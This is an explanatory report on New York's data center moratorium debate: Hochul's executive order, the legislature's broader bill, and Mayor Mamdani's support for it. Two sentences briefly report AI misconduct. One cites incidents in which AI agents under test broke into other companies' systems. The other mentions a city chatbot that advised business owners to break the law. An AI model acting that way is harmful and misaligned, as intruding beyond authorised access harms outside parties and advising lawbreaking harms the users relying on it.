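# Mayor Mamdani's support for a wider New York data center moratorium

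## Data centers in New York and how the state came to pause them

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store and process data for businesses, websites and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026 New York became the first US state to stop issuing environmental permits for the largest new ones, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a pause by executive order. The state legislature had passed a wider pause in June as part of the Responsible Data Center Development Act. On 19 October New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would push Hochul to sign that bill, but as of early December she had neither signed nor vetoed it. Neither measure closes data centers that are already running.

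### What a data center is, and what a megawatt means

Most data centers look like warehouses from the outside. They contain racks of servers, power equipment, backup generators for grid failures, and a great deal of cooling machinery, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Some centers recirculate their cooling water in a closed loop, while others evaporate it and need a steady fresh supply.

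New York is a minor market for data centers. Senator George Borrello, an opponent of the bill, said in the Senate debate that the state had roughly 120 to 140, compared with 550 in Northern Virginia alone (*The Stenographic Record* of the New York State Senate, 2026). The gap in electricity use is wider. At the end of 2025, the New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation and Virginia had 11,275, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited by Inside Climate News in *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

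New data centers are so much bigger because of AI. Hosting a company's email or payroll takes modest computing power, which operators can spread over many buildings. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes thousands of processors that use a lot of electricity. They work on one calculation for weeks and constantly exchange results, so developers want them close together. Answering people's questions once the model is in use takes even more processors. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, told her colleagues that people tend to count the water a model uses per query and leave out training, which she said never really stops.

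"Hyperscale" is the industry's term for the largest data centers. New York officials use it for those of 50 megawatts or more, but Gonzalez used it in debate for those of 20 megawatts or more. The bill defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of one megawatt or more, but its moratorium covers only "large data centers". These are data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026).

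A megawatt (MW) is one million watts. It measures how fast a building draws electricity at a given moment, much as miles per hour measures speed. The amount used over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A building that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a building that draws 20 MW all year uses 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 megawatt-hours, and one that draws 50 MW uses 438,000.

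Households make those numbers easier to picture. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes what homes use in each state, and in EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* the average New York residential customer uses 571 kilowatt-hours a month. That is 6,852 kilowatt-hours a year, or 6.852 megawatt-hours. (The year chosen hardly matters: EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill* has 566 a month.) Dividing one by the other gives this:

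| Peak demand | Electricity in a year at full load | New York households that use as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW, the smallest center the bill counts | 8,760 MWh | about 1,300 |
| 20 MW, where the bill's pause begins | 175,200 MWh | about 25,600 |
| 50 MW, where officials' "hyperscale" begins | 438,000 MWh | about 63,900 |
| 300 MW, a center proposed near Syracuse | 2,628,000 MWh | about 383,500 |

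These figures are upper limits because both thresholds are based on peak demand, and a data center does not run at its peak every hour of the year. One that averaged 80 percent of a 20 MW peak would use as much electricity as about 20,500 households. The figures are still consistent with Gonzalez's statement to legislators in June that one megawatt was enough for a thousand homes.

### Who approves a data center

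No agency in New York licenses data centers as such. A developer collects separate approvals from several bodies, each of which reviews its own part of the project.

The town, village or city decides whether its zoning allows a data center on the site, and it issues the building permit. Local industrial development agencies, which can offer tax breaks, also negotiate with the developer. Many of the early disputes were local. Gonzalez told the Senate that the Town of Dryden banned data centers while the state had no rules of its own. In Lysander, a town of 23,000 people west of Syracuse, a developer proposed the 300 MW center in the table above, and the town board voted for a six-month moratorium to review its zoning. Senator Rachel May, who represents the town, said that residents kept asking where the state was. By one estimate, the center would use twice as much water as the whole town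 does now, and May did not think a town board could reasonably work out where that water, or the 300 megawatts, would come from.

The state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) becomes involved when a project has particular effects on the environment. It issues air permits, which backup generators or an on-site power plant may need, and permits related to water and to building in wetlands. The permits a data center needs depend on its design and site. Because large projects commonly need a DEC permit, the permitting process is a convenient way for the state to pause them, and both the governor's order and the bill use it.

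Data centers get their electricity connections through a separate process. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's power grid, studies whether the grid can take a large new user, and the local utility makes the connection. Gonzalez says developers wait in a queue for two to five years. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026), a release from her office the day after the bill passed, counted 28 large data centers in that queue, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each on average. Running at full power all year, they would use about 85 million megawatt-hours, compared with about 51 million for the 7.4 million residential customers in EIA's 2024 table. Developers in the queue don't have to build, and they often drop out of such queues, so the total reflects what companies have asked about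 and is a poor forecast of what New York will get.

The Public Service Commission (PSC), staffed by the Department of Public Service (DPS), regulates the utilities and approves their rates, so it has a large say in whether data centers or other customers pay for the new wires and substations. The PSC already had a proceeding on data centers under way when the Senate voted, and Gonzalez described the bill as working in tandem with it.

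During a pause on DEC permits, all the other steps can continue. A developer can keep its place in the NYISO queue and go on talking to the town, so Gonzalez thought one year would not set projects back much. When Senator Mario Mattera, who opposed the bill, asked her how it would affect local control, she said that the moratorium applied only to a DEC permit and that towns would go on granting or refusing their own. In his speech after the questions, Mattera still told the chamber that such a bill "supersedes all local laws". Gonzalez was right that towns would keep their power to refuse a data center, but a town that wanted one could still have to wait a year for the state, which was the stronger part of the opponents' complaint.

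### From the first bill to October 2026

The first proposal was much tougher than anything that followed. Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced the bill, S9144, on 6 February 2026. Food & Water Watch, the advocacy group behind much of the campaign, announced it in *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026). The bill would have stopped new permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for at least three years and ninety days. *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that this would have applied to local permits as well as state ones.

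About a dozen states had proposals to pause or ban data centers in 2026, according to Inside Climate News. In April, Maine's legislature became the first to approve a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Advocates and lawmakers rallied for the New York bill at the Capitol in Albany on 13 May, with about three weeks of the session left.

A different bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642), reached the floor. Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced it on Monday 1 June, and Assemblymember Didi Barrett, chair of the Assembly's energy committee, sponsored the Assembly version (A11560). *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reported the next day that it would probably pass that week. The sponsor's announcement, *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill to Address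 Sustainability, Energy* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists six earlier bills that were combined into the act. One was the Krueger moratorium, and the others covered matters such as energy use, costs, water and grid modernization. The act therefore also includes measures that would outlast the pause, such as separate electricity and water rates for large data centers.

The moratorium had shrunk to one year. Advocates had sought three, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill a compromise, King (2026) reported in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*. Gonzalez said on the floor that the cut was a response to opposition the sponsors had been hearing, some of it from the construction unions. The unions opposed the one-year version too. The legislature also dropped S9144's proposed freeze on local permits, so the June bill holds back only DEC's.

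Both houses passed the bill on Thursday 4 June, the last scheduled day of the session. The Assembly voted first, 102 to 39 by the count in Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

Best Law Firms reports the Senate vote as 44 to 16, but TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives it as 43 to 17. The New York State Senate transcript supports 44 to 16. The Secretary first read Senator Pamela Helming's name among those opposed, then said "excuse me" and moved her to the affirmative. That left sixteen names in opposition, and the Secretary announced 44 ayes and 16 nays. The 43 to 17 figure most likely comes from counting Helming as a no, though a senator can also ask to change a vote after the announcement.

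Governor Hochul had no visible role in the bill. On the Senate floor, Senator Mark Walczyk asked Gonzalez whether she had negotiated it with Hochul's office. She answered by explaining the legislative process, and he asked again. She then said she had negotiated it with her colleagues, the Senate's leadership and the Assembly, and that the question of a veto was one for Hochul.

Hochul had talked of putting New York at the front of the AI industry and had said that data centers were a matter for municipalities. She was also up for re-election in November. On 14 July she changed course with Executive Order No. 62, which paused environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to one year while the state writes rules on their effects on the grid, water, land and noise. The order's threshold is 50 MW, compared with 20 MW in the bill. Inside Climate News reported that four hyperscale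 centers were operating in New York at the time and applications were pending for 39 more. Five weeks earlier, Gonzalez's office had found only 28 in the NYISO queue, even though the bill's threshold is lower, so the two counts probably come from different lists.

The order gave New York a moratorium but did not settle the bill's fate. Some supporters of the bill welcomed the order as a first step and kept asking for the rest of the bill's measures. Hochul made no decision on the bill over the summer and early autumn, and on 19 October Mamdani joined their call. A mayor has no formal role in whether a state bill becomes law, so he could only put pressure on the governor.

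## What Mamdani said and what he endorsed

Mamdani said on the evening of Monday 19 October that he would push Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act. He was speaking at the "People's AI Assembly" at Webster Hall, a concert venue in Manhattan. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and More Perfect Union, a news outlet that covers labor and corporate power, held the event. The actress Ilana Glazer interviewed him on stage and asked whether he would push Hochul to sign the bill. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*, a report for the technology site Gizmodo, described his one-word answer as a "simple and resolute" yes.

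The crowd was friendly. Some people in the line outside carried "no data center" signs, and the audience booed a video of technology executives. Yildirim reported no follow-up question, and in that account Mamdani did not say how or when he would push the governor, or why he preferred the bill to the pause she had already imposed.

By asking the governor to sign the act, Mamdani was still asking for more than a pause. A New York governor can strike individual items from a budget bill but must sign or veto an ordinary bill as a whole, and this act includes permanent rules on electricity rates, labor and renewable energy that Glazer did not ask about. Mamdani may not hold a view on each of them. New York governors and legislators also often agree to amend a bill as a condition of the governor's signature, and he has not indicated whether he would accept a narrower version.

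### The "abdication" remark

Mamdani's best-known line from the evening was about the city's AI policy, not the bill. He said the question guiding that policy was "what we can do in the face of a complete abdication of federal law". A reader could easily take the remark as his reason for backing the bill, because Gizmodo's headline is about the bill and the line beneath it quotes the word "abdication", but Yildirim did not connect the remark to the bill.

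In the Gizmodo report, the remark comes just before Mamdani's complaint that national debate treats AI as an arms race with China. Yildirim then described two city policies, a one-year ban on generative AI for students through eighth grade and a measure against real estate listings that fail to disclose AI use. Mamdani said these showed that current laws could hold AI companies accountable. On this reading, the remark explains what the city does with its own powers, while the data center bill depends on state powers.

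TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* also quotes Mamdani's phrase "complete abdication of federal law", but presents it as his criticism of how little regulation followed a series of incidents in which AI agents under test broke into other companies' systems. The writer, rather than Mamdani, may have made the link to those incidents, and the article does not mention the bill. Since both outlets quote the phrase, he almost certainly said it. He may also think that federal inaction is a good reason for New York to regulate data centers, but neither outlet quotes him saying so.

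### What he was not asking for

Mamdani did not propose the bill, which the legislature had passed four and a half months earlier. He had no vote on it because he had left the Assembly to become mayor. Its Senate sponsor, Gonzalez, is a fellow democratic socialist who represents parts of Manhattan, Brooklyn and Queens (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Gizmodo described Mamdani as supporting a "major expansion" of the moratorium. That is accurate relative to Hochul's order, but the legislature had passed the wider pause before she issued her narrower version.

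Mamdani also did not endorse a national moratorium at Webster Hall. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had proposed one in March 2026, according to Semafor. Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance* includes a clip of Ocasio-Cortez saying their legislation would "hit the brakes on construction of new data centers" until Congress had dealt with several of the main harms from AI. Their proposal goes much further than the New York bill. It would stop construction in every state until Congress acted, while the New York bill would pause one state agency's permits for one year and exempt projects already under construction.

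Democrats in Congress had not agreed on the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez approach either. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey proposed his own nationwide moratorium in June, and The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* contrasted Ocasio-Cortez's bill with a competing resolution from Representative Ro Khanna of California. Politicians could support a national pause without criticizing Hochul's order. On 7 October Ocasio-Cortez campaigned with the governor in Dutchess County, north of New York City, and said Hochul was among the leaders in challenging data centers, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (2026).

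Mamdani also did not announce a moratorium for New York City, which is the pause he would have had most power to bring about.

### What the city could do itself

In May, before she changed her mind, Hochul told reporters that siting data centers was a land-use decision and so "the purview of local governments" (French, 2026, *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*). In New York City, that leaves the decision to Mamdani and the City Council.

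The city's zoning resolution sets out which uses each district allows. If the zoning allows a data center on a site and the plans meet the building code, the Department of Buildings generally has to issue the permit, so a mayor could not simply tell the department to refuse data centers. He could have his planning department draft a zoning change, such as a special permit for data centers above a certain size. The City Planning Commission, where the mayor appoints seven of the thirteen members, would vote on the change, followed by the City Council. The Council can also pass a local law, which the mayor may sign or veto, and two-thirds of the Council's members can override a veto.

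These powers would remain if Hochul signed the bill, because its pause does not affect local approvals, according to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. The city could have a stricter policy alongside the state's.

Other local governments have passed or proposed their own restrictions. In June the town board of East Fishkill, in Dutchess County, passed a three-year moratorium after residents learned of a possible 1,000 MW data center, which WAMC reported could have been the largest in the state. In New Jersey, across the Hudson from Manhattan, Jersey City's mayor and council introduced an ordinance to ban new data centers permanently.

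Mamdani does not appear to have proposed anything of the kind. One reason may be that the giant projects behind the political fight are elsewhere in the state, where land is cheaper. But most of the state's data centers are in Manhattan and Buffalo, according to a count that Casper cited.

Speaker Julie Menin introduced a City Council bill on 29 January 2026 that would require a study of whether data centers could operate in the city, according to a Council summary (NYC Council, 2026). The mayor's sustainability office would have to identify possible sites and examine the effects on the grid, water supply, utility rates and neighbors. It would then recommend changes to local law or zoning "to facilitate the building of data centers", along with ways to limit the harm. The study's stated aim is to help data centers get built, though it could also give a mayor evidence for restrictions. An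 earlier version of the bill, listed under 25 November 2025 (NYC Council, 2025), expired at the end of the session.

City officials can only urge the state to pass the bill. The Albany Common Council voted 13 to 0 on 6 July for a resolution supporting the statewide pause, according to WAMC's *Albany council supports statewide data center construction pause* (2026). The owner of a former convent in Albany had announced plans for a data center there, and about 25 protesters came to back the resolution. Neither the resolution nor Mamdani's "yes" had legal force, but Mamdani, unlike the council, has a large national following and regular dealings with the governor.

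### How his position developed

As late as July, Mamdani had said little about AI. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) referred to his "relative silence on AI". He had scrapped a city chatbot that advised business owners to break the law, and he had told the magazine in April that he didn't use ChatGPT or Claude. The article came out six days after Hochul's order and quotes him on AI in government but not on data centers. His spokesperson came nearest to stating a position, saying that the city would not adopt AI at the expense of workers, the environment or civil rights. In the same period, his interim economic development chief welcomed the AI company Anthropic's plans to expand its New York office.

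Mamdani became more outspoken in September. At City Hall on September 14, he discussed recent news about AI. In *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, Edwards (2026) quoted him using the words "incredibly alarming" but found him not very specific about how the city could act.

Later that month, in an interview before a live audience during Climate Week, Mamdani urged people who worry about the climate to join the movement against data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Mamdani on extreme weather, DoorDash, and why Trump likes him so much* (2026). He said many people who oppose a data center near their home may not think of that as a climate concern. He called the opposition "one of the most bipartisan issues in this country right now" and thought the same people could form a coalition against climate change, Mother Jones reported. The magazine's accounts do not mention him asking for a particular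 law.

Polling supports the claim about bipartisanship among voters. The Nation reported that 71 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, oppose building data centers. An August Siena University poll found that New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Candidates were more divided. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican running against Hochul, opposed the pause and accused her of saying no to the world's fastest-growing industry.

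Mamdani made his fullest statement two weeks after Webster Hall, in an interview that WIRED published on 3 November, election day. Katie Drummond, the magazine's global editorial director, interviewed him at City Hall, and *Our Risk, Their Reward* (MacFie, 2026) summarized the conversation. Mamdani said the opposition to data centers gave him "a real sense of hope" because it crossed party lines. His example was Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, with whom he said he had little else in common.

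He also explained why he shared that opposition. He said people feared what data centers would do to their electricity rates and environment, and were rejecting a way of governing AI that he summed up as "our risk, their reward", meaning that the public bears the risks of the technology while its owners collect the gains. This is closer to an argument for the bill than anything in the 19 October reports, and it does not depend on what the federal government has or hasn't done.

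Drummond then noted that Mamdani had supported a one-year state pause on data center construction, and asked what should come next. The exchange does not show whether they meant the order or the bill, since both set a one-year limit and her description fits them about equally well. The bill answers her question with rules that would outlast its moratorium, but in MacFie's summary Mamdani did not mention them. He said instead that AI companies disclose so little, deliberately in his view, that it is almost impossible to know "how much this query is actually costing us as a society". When Drummond asked him to clarify, he said he meant the lack of data about energy use.

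Missing data is a reason to make companies disclose it. It supports a pause only if building in the meantime would do harm that is hard to undo, which is plausible for power lines and wells but has to be argued separately. The bill would only partly address Mamdani's complaint. It would require developers of large data centers to disclose a project's expected energy and water impacts at a public hearing, according to National Law Review. This would help a town judge a building, but it wouldn't show how much energy a chatbot query uses, because one building can handle many kinds of work and a company can spread its queries over many buildings.

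### Mamdani and Hochul

Mamdani had appeared with the governor earlier on 19 October, before promising that night to push her. At the event, which was about expanding childcare in the city, he called her more committed to New York City than many of her predecessors and attacked Blakeman at length, according to JNS's *Mamdani Says Blakeman Trying to ‘Exploit’ Fear of New Yorkers* (2026).

Mamdani had endorsed Hochul for re-election, although he had criticized her before he took office. When Drummond asked why he endorsed her, he cited childcare. On the eighth day of his term, Hochul agreed to provide $1.2 billion to care for the city's two-year-olds, and he said the program would grow from 2,000 children to 12,000 the following year. NPR's *Zohran Mamdani says Iran war speaks to a 'broken kind of politics'* (2026) described her as one of the doubters who had become his allies on some issues.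 She also came to support a tax on expensive second homes in the city, which he had presented as keeping his promise to "tax the rich".

This alliance gives Mamdani access to the governor but not much leverage. The city depends on Albany for money and for permission to raise most taxes, while Hochul can decide on a data center bill without City Hall. In October, though, she needed votes in the city, and she had made her own pause a centerpiece of her campaign. Mamdani's promise may have been so short because a public quarrel over whether her pause went far enough would probably have helped Blakeman, who wanted no pause.

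Eight days after the Webster Hall event, Hochul still had not taken a position on the bill. She said that whatever she decided, data centers would have to "bring their own power" or pay a premium for electricity, WXXI News reported. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred her order to the bill, so Mamdani's answer put him at odds with much of the city's technology industry.

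After the election, Mamdani could press Hochul without any risk of helping her opponent. The deadline also made pressure more useful. Hochul had until the end of the year, and because the session had ended, the bill would die if she left it unsigned for 30 days after receiving it, according to Mintz. Yet Mamdani seems to have done nothing further in public. By early December, no open letter to the governor or announced lobbying effort by City Hall had come to light. The bill's supporters kept campaigning. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that Gonzalez spoke at a rally on 2 December, when the bill had not yet reached the governor.

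## The present pause and the wider one in the bill

The governor's order is the only statewide pause in force while the bill awaits her decision. The bill would go further in most respects. It has a lower size threshold, pauses more kinds of approval, exempts fewer users and, if signed at the end of December, would probably keep the largest projects waiting longer. But it is more lenient toward projects already under construction, and few projects in the grid operator's queue fall between the two size thresholds.

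### What each pause covers

Executive Order No. 62 directs DEC to hold certain applications "in abeyance", which means keeping them on file without deciding them. It applies to discretionary permits, which officials may grant or refuse on their judgment, for building or expanding a data center of 50 MW or more. The order, as quoted by the law firm Linklaters, includes centers that "consume or can consume" that much power. A developer therefore could not avoid the pause by promising to run a 60 MW building at 45 MW.

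The order exempts applications that DEC had determined to be complete before it took effect on 14 July. An application is complete when the department has the information it needs to start its formal review, and a developer can spend months answering questions before then. The order also exempts ministerial approvals, which officials must issue to anyone who meets fixed conditions. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, an alert to the law firm's clients, gives registrations and coverage under a general permit as examples. A general permit is a standard set of conditions that a developer signs up to instead of applying for its own permit. The firm thinks these approvals could be a significant way for new projects to proceed.

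Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are also exempt, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* adds Empire AI to the exemptions. Empire AI is a consortium of public and private New York universities that share a supercomputer.

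The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) bars DEC from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a large data center until one year after the law takes effect. Including registrations extends the pause to routine approvals that the order does not cover.

The bill has two printed versions, one for each house. On 4 June the Senate substituted the Assembly's version for its own, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, so the Assembly's version is the one that passed. The pause is the same in both, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) has the same wording as the Assembly's version and the same drafting number on its first page.

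| | The order, in force since 14 July 2026 | The bill, if signed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW or more, including what a center "can consume" | 20 MW or more of peak demand |
| DEC approvals on hold | Discretionary permits | Every form of approval, including registrations |
| Exempt users | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care, Empire AI | Manufacturing, and research facilities that a public research institution owns, operates or controls |
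| Projects under way | Exempt if DEC had found the application complete before 14 July | Exempt if construction begins by the day the law takes effect; changes to existing permits and renewals are also exempt |
| Local permits | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| End of the pause | When DPS finishes its environmental review, with no deadline | One year after the law takes effect |
| Legal force | The governor's instruction to state agencies, which a governor can withdraw alone | A statute, which only another law can change |

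Gizmodo's phrase "major expansion" accurately describes the bill's threshold, its list of approvals and its short list of exempt users, but not its treatment of projects already under way, which is stricter for some developers and more lenient for others.

It also does not fit data centers that are already running and want to expand. The order explicitly covers expansions. The bill exempts any large data center that began construction before the law took effect, which includes every one now operating, and it separately exempts changes to permits that DEC has already issued. DEC might try to treat a new wing as new construction, since the bill does not define when construction begins. But the text favors the owner, because the sections on labor standards and community benefits explicitly mention expansions and the moratorium section does not. Kelles, a sponsor of the original moratorium proposal,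 reads the bill the same way, telling constituents in her August newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the pause does not affect existing data centers.

Signing the bill would not repeal Hochul's order. Unless she also withdrew the order, projects would have to comply with both, and the two together would be broader on every point than the order alone. If the bill replaced the order, the pause would end for some projects now on hold.

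### Six hypothetical projects

The table below shows how each measure, on its own, would affect six invented projects if Hochul signs the bill on 31 December 2026. "Can proceed" means only that DEC may decide the application. The town could still reject the project.

| Project | Under the order | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A new 30 MW site that needs an air permit | Can proceed: under 50 MW | Must wait until 31 December 2027 |
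| A 60 MW site with a complete application but no construction | Can proceed: complete before 14 July | Must wait |
| A 60 MW site under construction with an incomplete application | Must wait | Can proceed: construction has begun |
| A 60 MW site that needs no DEC permit | Can proceed | Can proceed, if it needs no DEC approval of any other kind |
| A private university's 55 MW research center | Can proceed: research use | Must wait |
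| Two 12 MW buildings under one owner on one site | Can proceed: 24 MW in total | Must wait, if they need any DEC approval |

The 60 MW site with a complete application and the 60 MW site under construction get opposite results because the order's pause depends on whether the application is complete, while the bill's depends on whether construction has begun. The developer with a complete application could still avoid the bill's pause if DEC issued the permit before Hochul signed the bill, because the bill does not cancel permits. It could also start building before she signed, and has had since June to do so, but a developer often cannot lawfully begin work without the permit it is waiting for.

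Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned in November that even the largest data centers can sometimes avoid state permits, depending on where and how developers build them (readMedia, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!*, 2026). For example, a developer might avoid needing a DEC permit by reusing an old factory, drawing water from the town's supply and staying clear of wetlands. Neither measure would stop that project at the state level.

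The bill would still leave fewer such gaps than the order. In New York, construction that disturbs an acre or more of soil generally needs coverage under DEC's general permit for stormwater. Hodgson Russ treats this coverage as ministerial and therefore outside the order. If DEC counted it as a "form of approval" under the bill, the pause would apply to almost any large data center on open land. The drafters probably intended that result, since they listed so many kinds of approval, but the bill does not mention general permits by name.

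Under the bill, a university research center's exemption would depend on who controls the building. A state university's center would be exempt under both measures, but a private university's or private hospital's would be exempt only under the order. These exemptions matter more under the bill because its threshold is 20 MW, compared with the order's 50 MW. The governor's office said that hospitals, research centers and education facilities typically use less than 50 MW, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). At 20 MW, some of them could plausibly qualify as large data centers, and the bill would not exempt the private ones.

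The two 12 MW buildings illustrate the bill's rule against splitting a project. The bill counts all facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site" as one data center, and "control" includes control by contract. The law firms' summaries of the order describe no similar rule. The order would not cover these buildings even if they were counted together, because 24 MW is below its threshold. A developer with two 30 MW buildings on one site would have more reason to ask DEC how it counts them.

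### When each pause would end

Hochul spoke of a one-year pause, but the order has no end date, as Foley & Lardner and other law firms have pointed out. It lasts until DPS finishes a generic environmental impact statement, which reviews data centers as a class rather than a single site, and an accompanying statement of findings. If that takes a year, the pause will end around 14 July 2027.

The bill would take effect as soon as Hochul signed it. If she signed it on 31 December 2026, DEC could not issue permits to large data centers before 31 December 2027. For projects of 50 MW or more, that would be about five and a half months after Hochul's target. But if the DPS review ran into 2028, the order would outlast the bill's moratorium.

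The bill also requires DEC to write its own environmental impact report on data centers, due 18 months after the bill becomes law. The deadline would be 30 June 2028, six months after the pause ended. DEC would have to post a draft for at least 120 days of public comment, so it would have to publish the draft by 2 March 2028. To finish before permits resumed, it would have to publish the draft by about 2 September 2027, eight months after the signature.

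This gap is a weakness in the bill. Kelles's newsletter presents the pause as time to understand the effects of data centers before the state approves more of the largest ones, but under the bill's dates, DEC could start approving them half a year before the study came out. The gap may be left over from the negotiations that shortened the moratorium. The order doesn't have this problem because its pause and study end together.

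The study itself would be broad. It would have to cover:

- the number, size and location of existing centers and active proposals, with the electricity and water they use;
- the temperature of the water they discharge, and their noise at regular intervals out to half a mile from the property line;
- greenhouse gases, electronic waste and the loss of farmland;
- effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles;
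- the public money that data centers receive.

DEC would hold hearings in at least five regions and recommend new laws and rules. It could reuse much of the DPS review, though the two agencies might duplicate work.

A separate rule on hearings would outlast the pause. Before DEC could issue any approval for a large data center, the developer would have to hold at least one in-person public hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice and at its own expense. The hearing would have to take place at least three months before the approval. This need not delay a project caught by the moratorium, because a developer that held its hearing by 30 September 2027 could receive a permit on the day the pause ended.

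The moratorium exempts construction already begun and permit renewals, but the hearing rule has no exemptions and could still delay those projects. If Hochul signed the bill on 31 December, a developer could hold a hearing on 30 January at the earliest and would then wait until 30 April for its permit. The bill refers to a host community where a center "is to be constructed", so DEC could reasonably limit the rule to new projects.

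### Progress on the order's review

The length of the present pause depends on a review that is still at an early stage. In September the PSC published a draft scope, a plan of what the environmental statement will cover. It also issued a "positive declaration", a formal finding that its proposals could significantly affect the environment and need a full study. According to a FingerLakes1.com staff report, *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), the draft covers the construction and operation of large data centers, as well as possible changes to how they connect to the grid and who pays.

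The public at first had 30 days to comment. On 16 October Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days and five public hearings, as the bill would require for DEC's report. Krueger said that average New Yorkers, if asked whether they knew they could comment, would "look at you like you have three heads" (New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026)). The deadline moved from 20 October to 4 November, which gave the public about 47 days. The new date appears in *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, an appeal to supporters by the environmental group NRDC.

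Environmental groups also object to the plan itself. Earthjustice and 23 others told the PSC that the draft was mainly about technical grid connection issues and would miss much of what worries New Yorkers. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's list of topics, which FingerLakes1.com reported to include groundwater, farmland, noise, odor, lighting and public health. The underlying dispute is over which scenarios the state compares. The groups say the draft's "no action" scenario assumes that data centers keep arriving without any new safeguards. A study using that baseline would measure the effects of changing the connection rules. The groups also want a scenario with no new or expanded data centers, which would let the state measure the effects of the centers themselves. That request seems fair because the review grew out of a moratorium on building them.

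New York City also filed comments in the order's review. Mamdani's government asked for clearer treatment of cumulative effects, grid reliability, water, environmental justice and climate, according to the Earthjustice statement. It has not visibly lobbied for the bill, however.

The order also gave DPS until the end of 2026 to hold a technical conference on connecting large users and until 12 February 2027 to publish a white paper with a full proposal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*. The conference took place on 28 October. Earthjustice complained in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) that presenters assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035 to 2040, and on 16 November the group asked for a second conference, on renewable energy.

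The review could finish in July 2027, but the schedule looks tight. The PSC has to settle the scope, and its staff must then write a draft statement, take comments, hold a hearing, publish a final version and adopt findings. Since the review covers changes to the connection rules, the draft statement will probably have to wait for the February white paper, which would leave about five months for the remaining steps. The longer comment periods and wider scope that the bill's supporters want would also take time, and every month of delay would extend the order's pause.

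### How many projects the lower threshold would catch

The lower threshold, 20 MW instead of 50 MW, is the most visible difference between the two measures, but it may affect few of the projects currently proposed. The best public evidence is the NYISO queue, where JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* counted 48 proposals at the end of 2025, compared with six in 2022. The combined load requested by the 48 proposals was about 12,000 MW, an average of 250 MW each.

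An average can hide small projects, so individual ones are worth checking. The New York State Reliability Council, which sets reliability rules for the grid, reproduced the queue as of 31 March 2026 (NYSRC, 2026). The first 39 projects listed, from Buffalo to Albany, total about 10,700 MW, with a median of 200 MW. Only two are at least 20 MW but under 50 MW. One is a 20 MW state health laboratory, not a data center. The other is a 45 MW "Site Master Plan Expansion" in Albany, and nothing in its name suggests a data center.

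However, the queue is a poor way to count data centers of that size. A new user has to go through NYISO's process only if it needs more than 10 MW from lines of 115 kilovolts or above, or more than 80 MW from lower-voltage lines, according to National Grid's *New York large load transmission interconnections*. A 30 MW data center on a lower-voltage line would deal only with its local utility and would not appear in the queue. The queue therefore probably understates the number of projects between 20 and 50 MW. The report that the bill requires from DEC would give a proper count.

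The bill's lower threshold would also affect how developers design new projects. Four requests in the list are for exactly 50 MW, including one from Digihost, a cryptocurrency mining company, in Niagara County and another that appears to be for a wastewater plant. A data center developer requesting 50 MW could avoid the order by trimming its plans by one megawatt, but would have to cut them by more than half to avoid the bill. Foley & Lardner warned developers just under 50 MW that a later compromise between Hochul and the legislature could still subject their projects to a pause.

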